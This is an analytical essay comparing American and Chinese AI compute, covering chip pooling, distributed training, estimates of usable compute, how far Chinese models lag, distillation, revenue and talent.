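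China Telecom has since trained a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, as its engineers describe in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). Keeping background programs off the processors that manage the work raised training speed by 1–2% on 512 chips, but by 5–10% on 8,192. Small delays waste more computing time on larger clusters because more chips have to wait.

Huawei chips can train large models, but no run described here used more than a small part of China's compute. If Meituan's chips were 910Cs, its cluster had about 38,000 H100e, or 2% of the 1.86 million inside China at the end of 2025. DeepSeek may try a larger run. It plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a Chinese newspaper report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

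### Training across distant sites

Developers divide training among chips in two main ways. They can split one copy of the model across many chips, which must exchange data constantly as they work through its layers. They can also run several copies, give each a different part of the training data, and combine the changes to the weights after every step. The second method, data parallelism, needs much less communication, so it works better over long distances.

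China Telecom divided its chips into tightly connected groups, each holding a complete copy of the model. The constant exchanges between chips stayed within each group, and only the combined changes to the model travelled over the slower links between groups. A state could try the same arrangement with each group in a different city.

The amount of data is still large. One full set of changes to China Telecom's model takes up 570 gigabytes, at two bytes for each of the model's 285 billion parameters. The table shows how long it would take to send one set.

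| Link | Speed | Time to send 570 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Typical home internet upload | 60 megabits per second | 21 hours |
| Dedicated 120 km optical link | 3.2 terabits per second | 1.4 seconds |
| Microsoft's network between data centres | 400 terabits per second | 0.01 seconds |

In China Telecom's tests on 1,024 chips, a training step took 25 to 36 seconds, so a good optical link would slow it only slightly. But Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model like DeepSeek's V3 over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

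The optical link in the table comes from *GeoPipe* (2025) and was built to lose no data in transit. Ordinary long-distance links are slower and less reliable, and one slow link delays every site. *Taming Latency and Bandwidth* (2025) describes two early attempts to train over such networks. DeepLink connected clusters in two cities 1,500 km apart, and Intellect-1 trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s in five countries. Training was possible in both cases, but slow links severely reduce its speed.

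Sites can also communicate less often by using DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind version for distant data centres that handles slow connections and hardware failures better.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) tested the approach on three supercomputers with different hardware. When the sites exchanged results every 1,000 steps, communication added only 6% to the work. But after 20,000 steps the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained at a single site. The researchers concluded that training across sites was useful for combining scattered computing time but was not yet competitive. They tested only one small model, and nobody knows how large the loss would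 be for a frontier model.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* finds that a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites, connected by 4,800 km of fibre, is technically feasible, but in that plan the developer builds the data centres and the network for the purpose. A government that pools existing chips has to start with the sites and connections their owners chose. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) notes that institutions also keep their chips behind firewalls and use incompatible software. A government can order them to cooperate, but its engineers still have to make the systems work together.

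China's national computing network is supposed to solve these problems, and MERICS reports that the state-backed lab leading part of the network helped Huawei develop its PanGu language models. But at the end of 2025, the network could assign work to only 97,000 H100e, or 5% of the compute inside China. That figure measures how much work the network can distribute among its members, and is little evidence of how large a single training run it could support.

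### Work that suits scattered chips

Much of an AI project doesn't require all its chips to work together.

| Work | What travels between sites | Suits scattered chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering users | Questions and answers | Yes |
| Small experiments | Programs and results | Yes |
| Generating training data | Finished text | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Attempts at tasks and, from time to time, new weights | Mostly |
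| Pretraining one large model | Changes to all the weights, often at every step | Only with fast links or some loss of quality |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and its developers adjust it according to the results. China Telecom generated the attempts on one set of chips and updated the model on another. When new weights were ready, unfinished attempts paused, then resumed with the updated model. The two sets can use different kinds of chips. For example, Nvidia's H20s could generate attempts while chips with faster arithmetic updated the model.

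Post-training also needs fewer chips. James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that the team needed only 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Final training runs take less than half of research compute at the companies that have disclosed the figure, so a state project could use scattered chips for a large part of its research.

### How much of China's pool would be usable?

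The table starts with the 1.86 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025 and subtracts the chips that a state project couldn't use. All amounts are in millions of H100e.

| Step | Cautious | Central | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips inside China | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| Share that is running | 60% | 80% | 92% |
| Needed for existing services | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Share of the rest that the project can gather | 50% | 75% | 90% |
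| Speed compared with rating | 80% | 92% | 100% |
| Usable compute | 0.21 | 0.73 | 1.24 |
| Share of the original total | 11% | 39% | 66% |

The central calculation is:

(1.86 × 0.80 − 0.43) × 0.75 × 0.92 ≈ 0.73 million H100e

The shares of running chips are based on a two-quarter delay between sale and use, a one-quarter delay, and CoreWeave's experience at the end of 2025. The amounts for existing services are based on ChinaTalk's range of 40 to 70% for inference chip utilization. In the speed adjustment, Huawei chips make up about 40% of the pool and deliver 80% of their rated performance in the central case, as in DeepSeek's tests, and 50% in the cautious case.

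No measurement supports the central assumption that the project can gather 75% of the country's compute, though it is close to the 71% gathered in the American takeover in AI 2027. China's national network is far below that level, so reaching 75% would require a government order and probably months of engineering. The result depends most on this assumption and the share of chips that are running. Changing either one alone moves the result between about 0.5 and 0.9 million.

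The cautious assumptions are unlikely to all be right at once, and so are the generous ones. Existing services might need more chips than the table allows, though. If ChinaTalk has underestimated Chinese inference by half, the central result falls to 0.43 million. Its training estimate is probably too low as well, but that doesn't affect the result because the state project would take over the chips used for training anyway.

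On nominal figures, China could have matched OpenAI's research compute of about 0.87 million H100e by pooling just under half of its chips. But even a project that took all the compute it could would have had 84% of OpenAI's research compute, on the central estimate of what was usable.

A single pretraining run would be smaller still. About half of the pool consists of Nvidia chips that are good at training, which excludes the H20. If half of those were in places with fast enough connections, the largest run could use:

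0.73 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.18 million H100e

The second half is a guess, but it gives an idea of the scale. Such a run would be almost five times the size of Meituan's cluster if Meituan used 910Cs, and about two-thirds the size of xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis.

### An American pool

The seven largest American owners had 15.6 million H100e of compute. Google's TPUs made up almost 4 million of that, Amazon's Trainium2s about 0.9 million, and Nvidia chips most of the rest. Combining the three in one run would probably be harder than combining Nvidia and AMD chips, which are closer in design. But an American project would have less need to mix them. The Trainium2s alone had half as much compute as all the chips inside China, and the project could use each type for separate runs or different stages of the work.

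American companies also have more experience training models across sites. *Multicluster training* describes how Google puts a complete copy of a model in each large group of TPUs and combines the results between groups. It also quotes a Microsoft executive saying the company could combine data centres around the world for training. But the two companies' networks are separate, and a national project would have to connect them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that large cloud companies could use the many unused fibre-optic cables that already cross the United States.

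The main obstacle is that many American chips are already in use. If 80% of the 15.6 million H100e were running, that was about 12.5 million. The five leading labs used 6.1 million, and the other 6.4 million served cloud customers, advertising, recommendations and other work. If the government left those 6.4 million alone, along with the half of the labs' compute that probably served their users, it could draw on the roughly 3.1 million that the labs used for research. Gathering 75% of that would give a project 2.3 million H100e, or 15% of the original 15.6 million.

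This is about three times the 0.73 million usable in China, while the nominal American pool is 8.4 times the size of China's. The ratio falls because the calculation counts most of China's chips without an identified job as spare, but counts every American chip outside the labs as busy. Some of those American chips must be idle too, and the government could interrupt less important work. If it took half of the 6.4 million H100e outside the labs, the American project would have 4.7 million and the ratio would rise to more than 6.

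## Which count says most about who leads in AI?

A government would pool its country's chips only if it expected one very large project to be worth more than the work those chips were already doing. Analysts disagree about whether such a project would be. Lennart Heim, in a 2025 commentary for RAND, favours total compute because it limits how widely a country can use AI and how many developers it can support. The AI Futures Project looks at the compute in the largest project, which it expects to build the strongest model.

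### Total compute or one large project

Heim compares compute to factory equipment and AI systems to workers. A country with far fewer chips can still build a frontier model, but it can't do everything else on the same scale. Its companies will also have higher unit costs, because they spread fixed costs over less output. Heim expects the larger country's advantage to compound as wide use of AI raises productivity. He puts the American lead at roughly 10 to 1, though the shares in his chart, 77% and 12%, give 6.4 to 1.

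Counting "AI workers" can mislead because many copies of a weaker model can't always do a stronger model's job. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, 41 flaws to exploit in software that powers the Chrome browser. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 cases on average. Doubling the number of copies of K3 would probably not have changed its result much.

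Heim thinks gaps between individual models are temporary and that the capacity to deploy AI across an economy matters more. This view is reasonable for work that a six-month-old model can do as well as a new one, but weaker for cyberattacks or scientific research, where being first can matter a great deal.

The AI Futures Project bases its argument on a forecast that AI systems will take over much of AI research in 2027 or 2028. Progress would then speed up, and the AI project with the most compute would pull ahead. Chips that serve customers or belong to rival labs would contribute nothing to that project. The group's forecasts therefore depend heavily on how far each country pools its chips.

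But the group also says that secrets leak, because labs learn about one another's methods by talking to a rival's model, reading papers and hiring away researchers. It thinks this is why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. If rivals catch up that quickly, a project with twice the compute may gain only a few months.

The group replies that months would matter much more once AI did the research. In its model, a thousandfold increase in research talent speeds up progress 25-fold, with compute for experiments limiting the gain. Three months at that speed would bring more than six years of progress at today's rate. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from using AI in AI research "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected this to change within a few years. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use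 of coding agents was doubling roughly every month, though this doesn't measure how much faster their research goes.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, but they didn't. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

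Governments now run their own tests of AI models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Its July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2 with American models on cyberattack tasks. Some estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Since the best open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, these estimates measure nearly the same gap as comparisons between American and Chinese models.

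| Estimate | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the frontier | about 6 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on cyberattack tasks | 4 to 7 |
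| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cyberattack tasks | 6 to 7 |

Part of the spread comes from the definition of a lag. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 in late March, and OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in mid-April. DeepSeek was therefore a little over eight months behind the model that scored just below it and seven and a half months behind the one just above. These two figures differ more when releases are further apart. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through both sets of scores and measure the distance between them. The lag also grows by a month every month until the follower releases a better model.

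Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. CAISI's results show how much such averages depend on which tests are used. The table compares GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that was available only to selected organisations.

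| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Exploiting software flaws | 21.4% | 57.2% |

Both models score close to the maximum on the first two tests, so neither can score much higher than the other. The program-rewriting test is also private, so developers can't train a model on its questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on this test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

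Moonshot made a similar claim for Kimi K3, saying it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). In the joint government test, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The test covered only cyber skills, so K3 may have been closer in other areas.

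### Why a large compute gap gives a short lag

The largest Chinese lab probably had about a ninth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year. If a model's quality depended only on its developer's chips, the lag would be:

lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(growth per year)

With a ratio of 9 and fourfold annual growth, the lag is 1.6 years, or 19 months. But methods also improve. If they cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, and every lab adopts them at once, each lab's effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the lag falls to 11 months. To reduce the lag to seven months, the Chinese lab would need a further advantage that roughly halved the compute it needs.

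Z.ai's lag is harder to explain. OpenAI spent 23 to 37 times as much as Z.ai on research compute in the periods covered by the available accounts. By the same calculation, that should give a lag of 15 to 17 months, but GLM-5.2 trailed by about six. Z.ai would have needed to use its compute 7 to 11 times as efficiently as the formula assumes, unless it had closed part of the spending gap with the money it raised in 2026.

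The AI Futures Project forecast in 2025 that China would lag by three to six months through 2028. It assumed that China would pool most of its chips, but China has stayed almost that close without a national project, so the lag seems to depend less on pooling than the forecast implied.

One reason is that a lab can concentrate its compute on final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's over roughly the following year. That is about $480 million for OpenAI, $27 million for Z.ai and $32 million for MiniMax. OpenAI outspent MiniMax 35 to 1 on all research compute but only 15 to 1 on final runs. A follower that knows which ideas work can skip many of the experiments. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's if its video models are excluded, so the evidence that followers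 do this is weak.

Followers also copy methods. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months, some with a fraction of the training compute. Epoch AI doubts that copying alone could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A new training run takes perhaps three months even when the lab knows exactly what to do, and the leader keeps improving during that time. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

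Training on another model's outputs, usually called distillation, helps followers more than leaders. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude, which might have supplied 100 billion tokens of training data. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distill its R1 model into smaller ones. A 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 79.8%, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold, which would be about enough to explain the short lags.

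That help may not last, because American labs can block suspicious accounts or keep their best models private. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. He pointed to original work that American researchers recognise, such as DeepSeek's version of the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to one another. DeepSeek's version needs less computation, and Z.ai has adopted it.

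The amount of compute behind a model is also a loose guide to its quality. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10^26 operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25, yet GPT-5 scored 150 and Grok 4 scored 147. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 with 4.2 × 10^24, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. The compute estimates for the two American models are speculative, but Grok 4 would look inefficient even if they were far off. Compute does not determine which lab has the best model when the labs are of broadly similar size, but no Chinese lab had overcome a ten-to-one gap in compute to take the lead by the end of 2025.

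### Revenue, users and shortages

Heim's argument implies a wide gap in how much AI work each country's companies do, and revenue fits this well. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* gives Epoch AI's annualized revenue figures for September 2026. Anthropic earned about $65 billion and OpenAI $40 billion. ByteDance earned about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Z.ai $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion. Together, the two American labs earned almost ten times as much as the six Chinese companies combined.

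The gap in use is smaller than the gap in revenue, because Chinese prices are lower. A subscription to Z.ai's chatbot costs 79 yuan, about $12, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of model access and leave out other AI revenue. Anthropic's figure is also high relative to OpenAI's because, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic books the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI books only its share.

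China is much closer to the US in number of users. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen 170 million and DeepSeek 130 million, while ChatGPT has around 900 million weekly users. But casual users need very little compute. Business users running agents need far more, and they bring in most of the money.

Chinese labs say they can't get enough chips, and Understanding AI came to the same conclusion after visiting several of them. A lab short of compute has to choose between research and serving customers. DeepSeek reportedly puts more than 70% of its compute into training, while Lin Junyang's team at Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers.

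Open-weight models complicate Heim's argument, because a Chinese model doesn't have to run on Chinese chips. Z.ai released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash when it put the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to many models. Within three weeks, 26 companies were selling access to it there. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22%, while total use rose by 17%. DeepSeek likewise receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

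Evli (2026), an asset manager, cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese models' share of OpenRouter traffic rose from around 20% to 48% in the year to June 2026. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and most people who use Claude don't go through it, so the figure is a poor measure of the whole market. It does show that a country short of chips can still get its models widely used. Companies other than the models' makers earn most of the revenue from running them, and some of those companies are American.

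Heim's prediction about the number of frontier companies has held up less well. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with dozens of strong Chinese developers. A compute shortage has not stopped China from supporting many companies a few months behind the frontier, though Heim could reply that none has built the world's best model. Investors helped support these companies. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), an account of a Rhodium Group report, says that Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about 9 billion in all of 2025.

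### Matching counts to kinds of leadership

A country can lead by having the best model, doing research fastest or using AI most widely, and each kind of lead depends on a different set of chips.

| Kind of leadership | Count that fits best | American lead, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | All compute of the largest lab | about 9 to 1 |
| Speed of research | Research compute of the leading labs | about 7 to 1 up to 23 to 1 for the largest labs |
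| Breadth of use | Compute that a country's companies can use, including rented chips | about 5 to 1 |

The largest lab's compute is a better guide to which country has the best model than the national total, because rival labs don't share chips. The size of the largest data centre matters too, because a single training run works best in one place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre. A Chinese lab that needed a very large cluster of domestic chips would therefore be at a bigger disadvantage than one would expect from the 9 to 1 ratio.

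The range for research speed depends on what share of its compute the largest Chinese lab uses for research. The 23 to 1 figure assumes only 20%. If the share is 70%, as DeepSeek's figure suggests, OpenAI had about seven times as much research compute. Adding up several labs' research compute makes sense because ideas spread between them, though rivals also repeat one another's experiments.

Test scores are a weak measure of research speed, because a steady lag means that both countries' models are improving at about the same rate, but the follower may be improving by copying. The origin of new methods is a better indicator. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), scaling laws and reasoning models, and suspects that having more compute for experiments is part of the reason.

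A measure of how widely a country's AI is used should include rented chips, since a Chinese company can serve customers from Malaysia as well as from home. This count is the closest to Heim's argument, and it gives the smallest American lead. That lead may be growing, though. The Rhodium report estimates that Chinese companies will invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States, which is nearly six times as much. If compute costs Chinese companies 60% more, as the AI Futures Project estimated in 2025, the investment in the United States would buy about nine times as much compute.

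### What chip counts leave out

Critics of the AI Futures Project mention talent more often than any other omission. Fortune (2026) reports that China produces 50 to 100% more PhDs in fields relevant to AI than the United States does, and that AI engineers in China earn about $57,000 a year. Epoch AI thinks the richest American labs probably have the best researchers, because they pay far more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

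The AI Futures Project thinks that even a talent advantage of two to four times would barely matter next to compute. Its own model doesn't quite support this. If a thousand times the talent makes research 25 times as fast, and speed rises as a fixed power of talent, that power is:

log 25 ÷ log 1,000 ≈ 0.47

Doubling talent would then make research 38% faster, and quadrupling it 91% faster. If compute has the remaining exponent of 0.53, a twofold lead in compute would make research about 45% faster, less than a fourfold lead in talent would. A ninefold lead in compute, like OpenAI's in 2025, would make research 3.2 times as fast and outweigh any talent gap the group considers. So talent could decide a race between pooled national projects of similar size, but probably not one between the labs as they are. The group notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff.

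The AI Futures Project and Epoch AI both think American labs are probably ahead on algorithms, though not by much, because methods spread. Overall, Epoch AI thinks efficiency matters but probably can't make up for a tenfold compute gap. It doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would change this.

Neither Heim nor the AI Futures Project treats energy as decisive in the short term. Heim estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips could take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, which would use more power. China has plenty of power but lacks the chips to use it on. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to find enough electricity through 2028.

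Chan thinks all of this measures only one of several races. He accepts that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to AGI mattered. But he argues that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI in factories, hospitals and public services, where China's manufacturing supply chains help. The robot maker Unitree produced more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Counts of data-centre chips don't measure the capacity to build such machines.

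How much these omissions matter depends on when the decisive advances in AI come. The AI Futures Project expects that China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if export controls are enforced as loosely as they were in 2025. The group agrees that China will be in a strong position if the decisive advances come only then.
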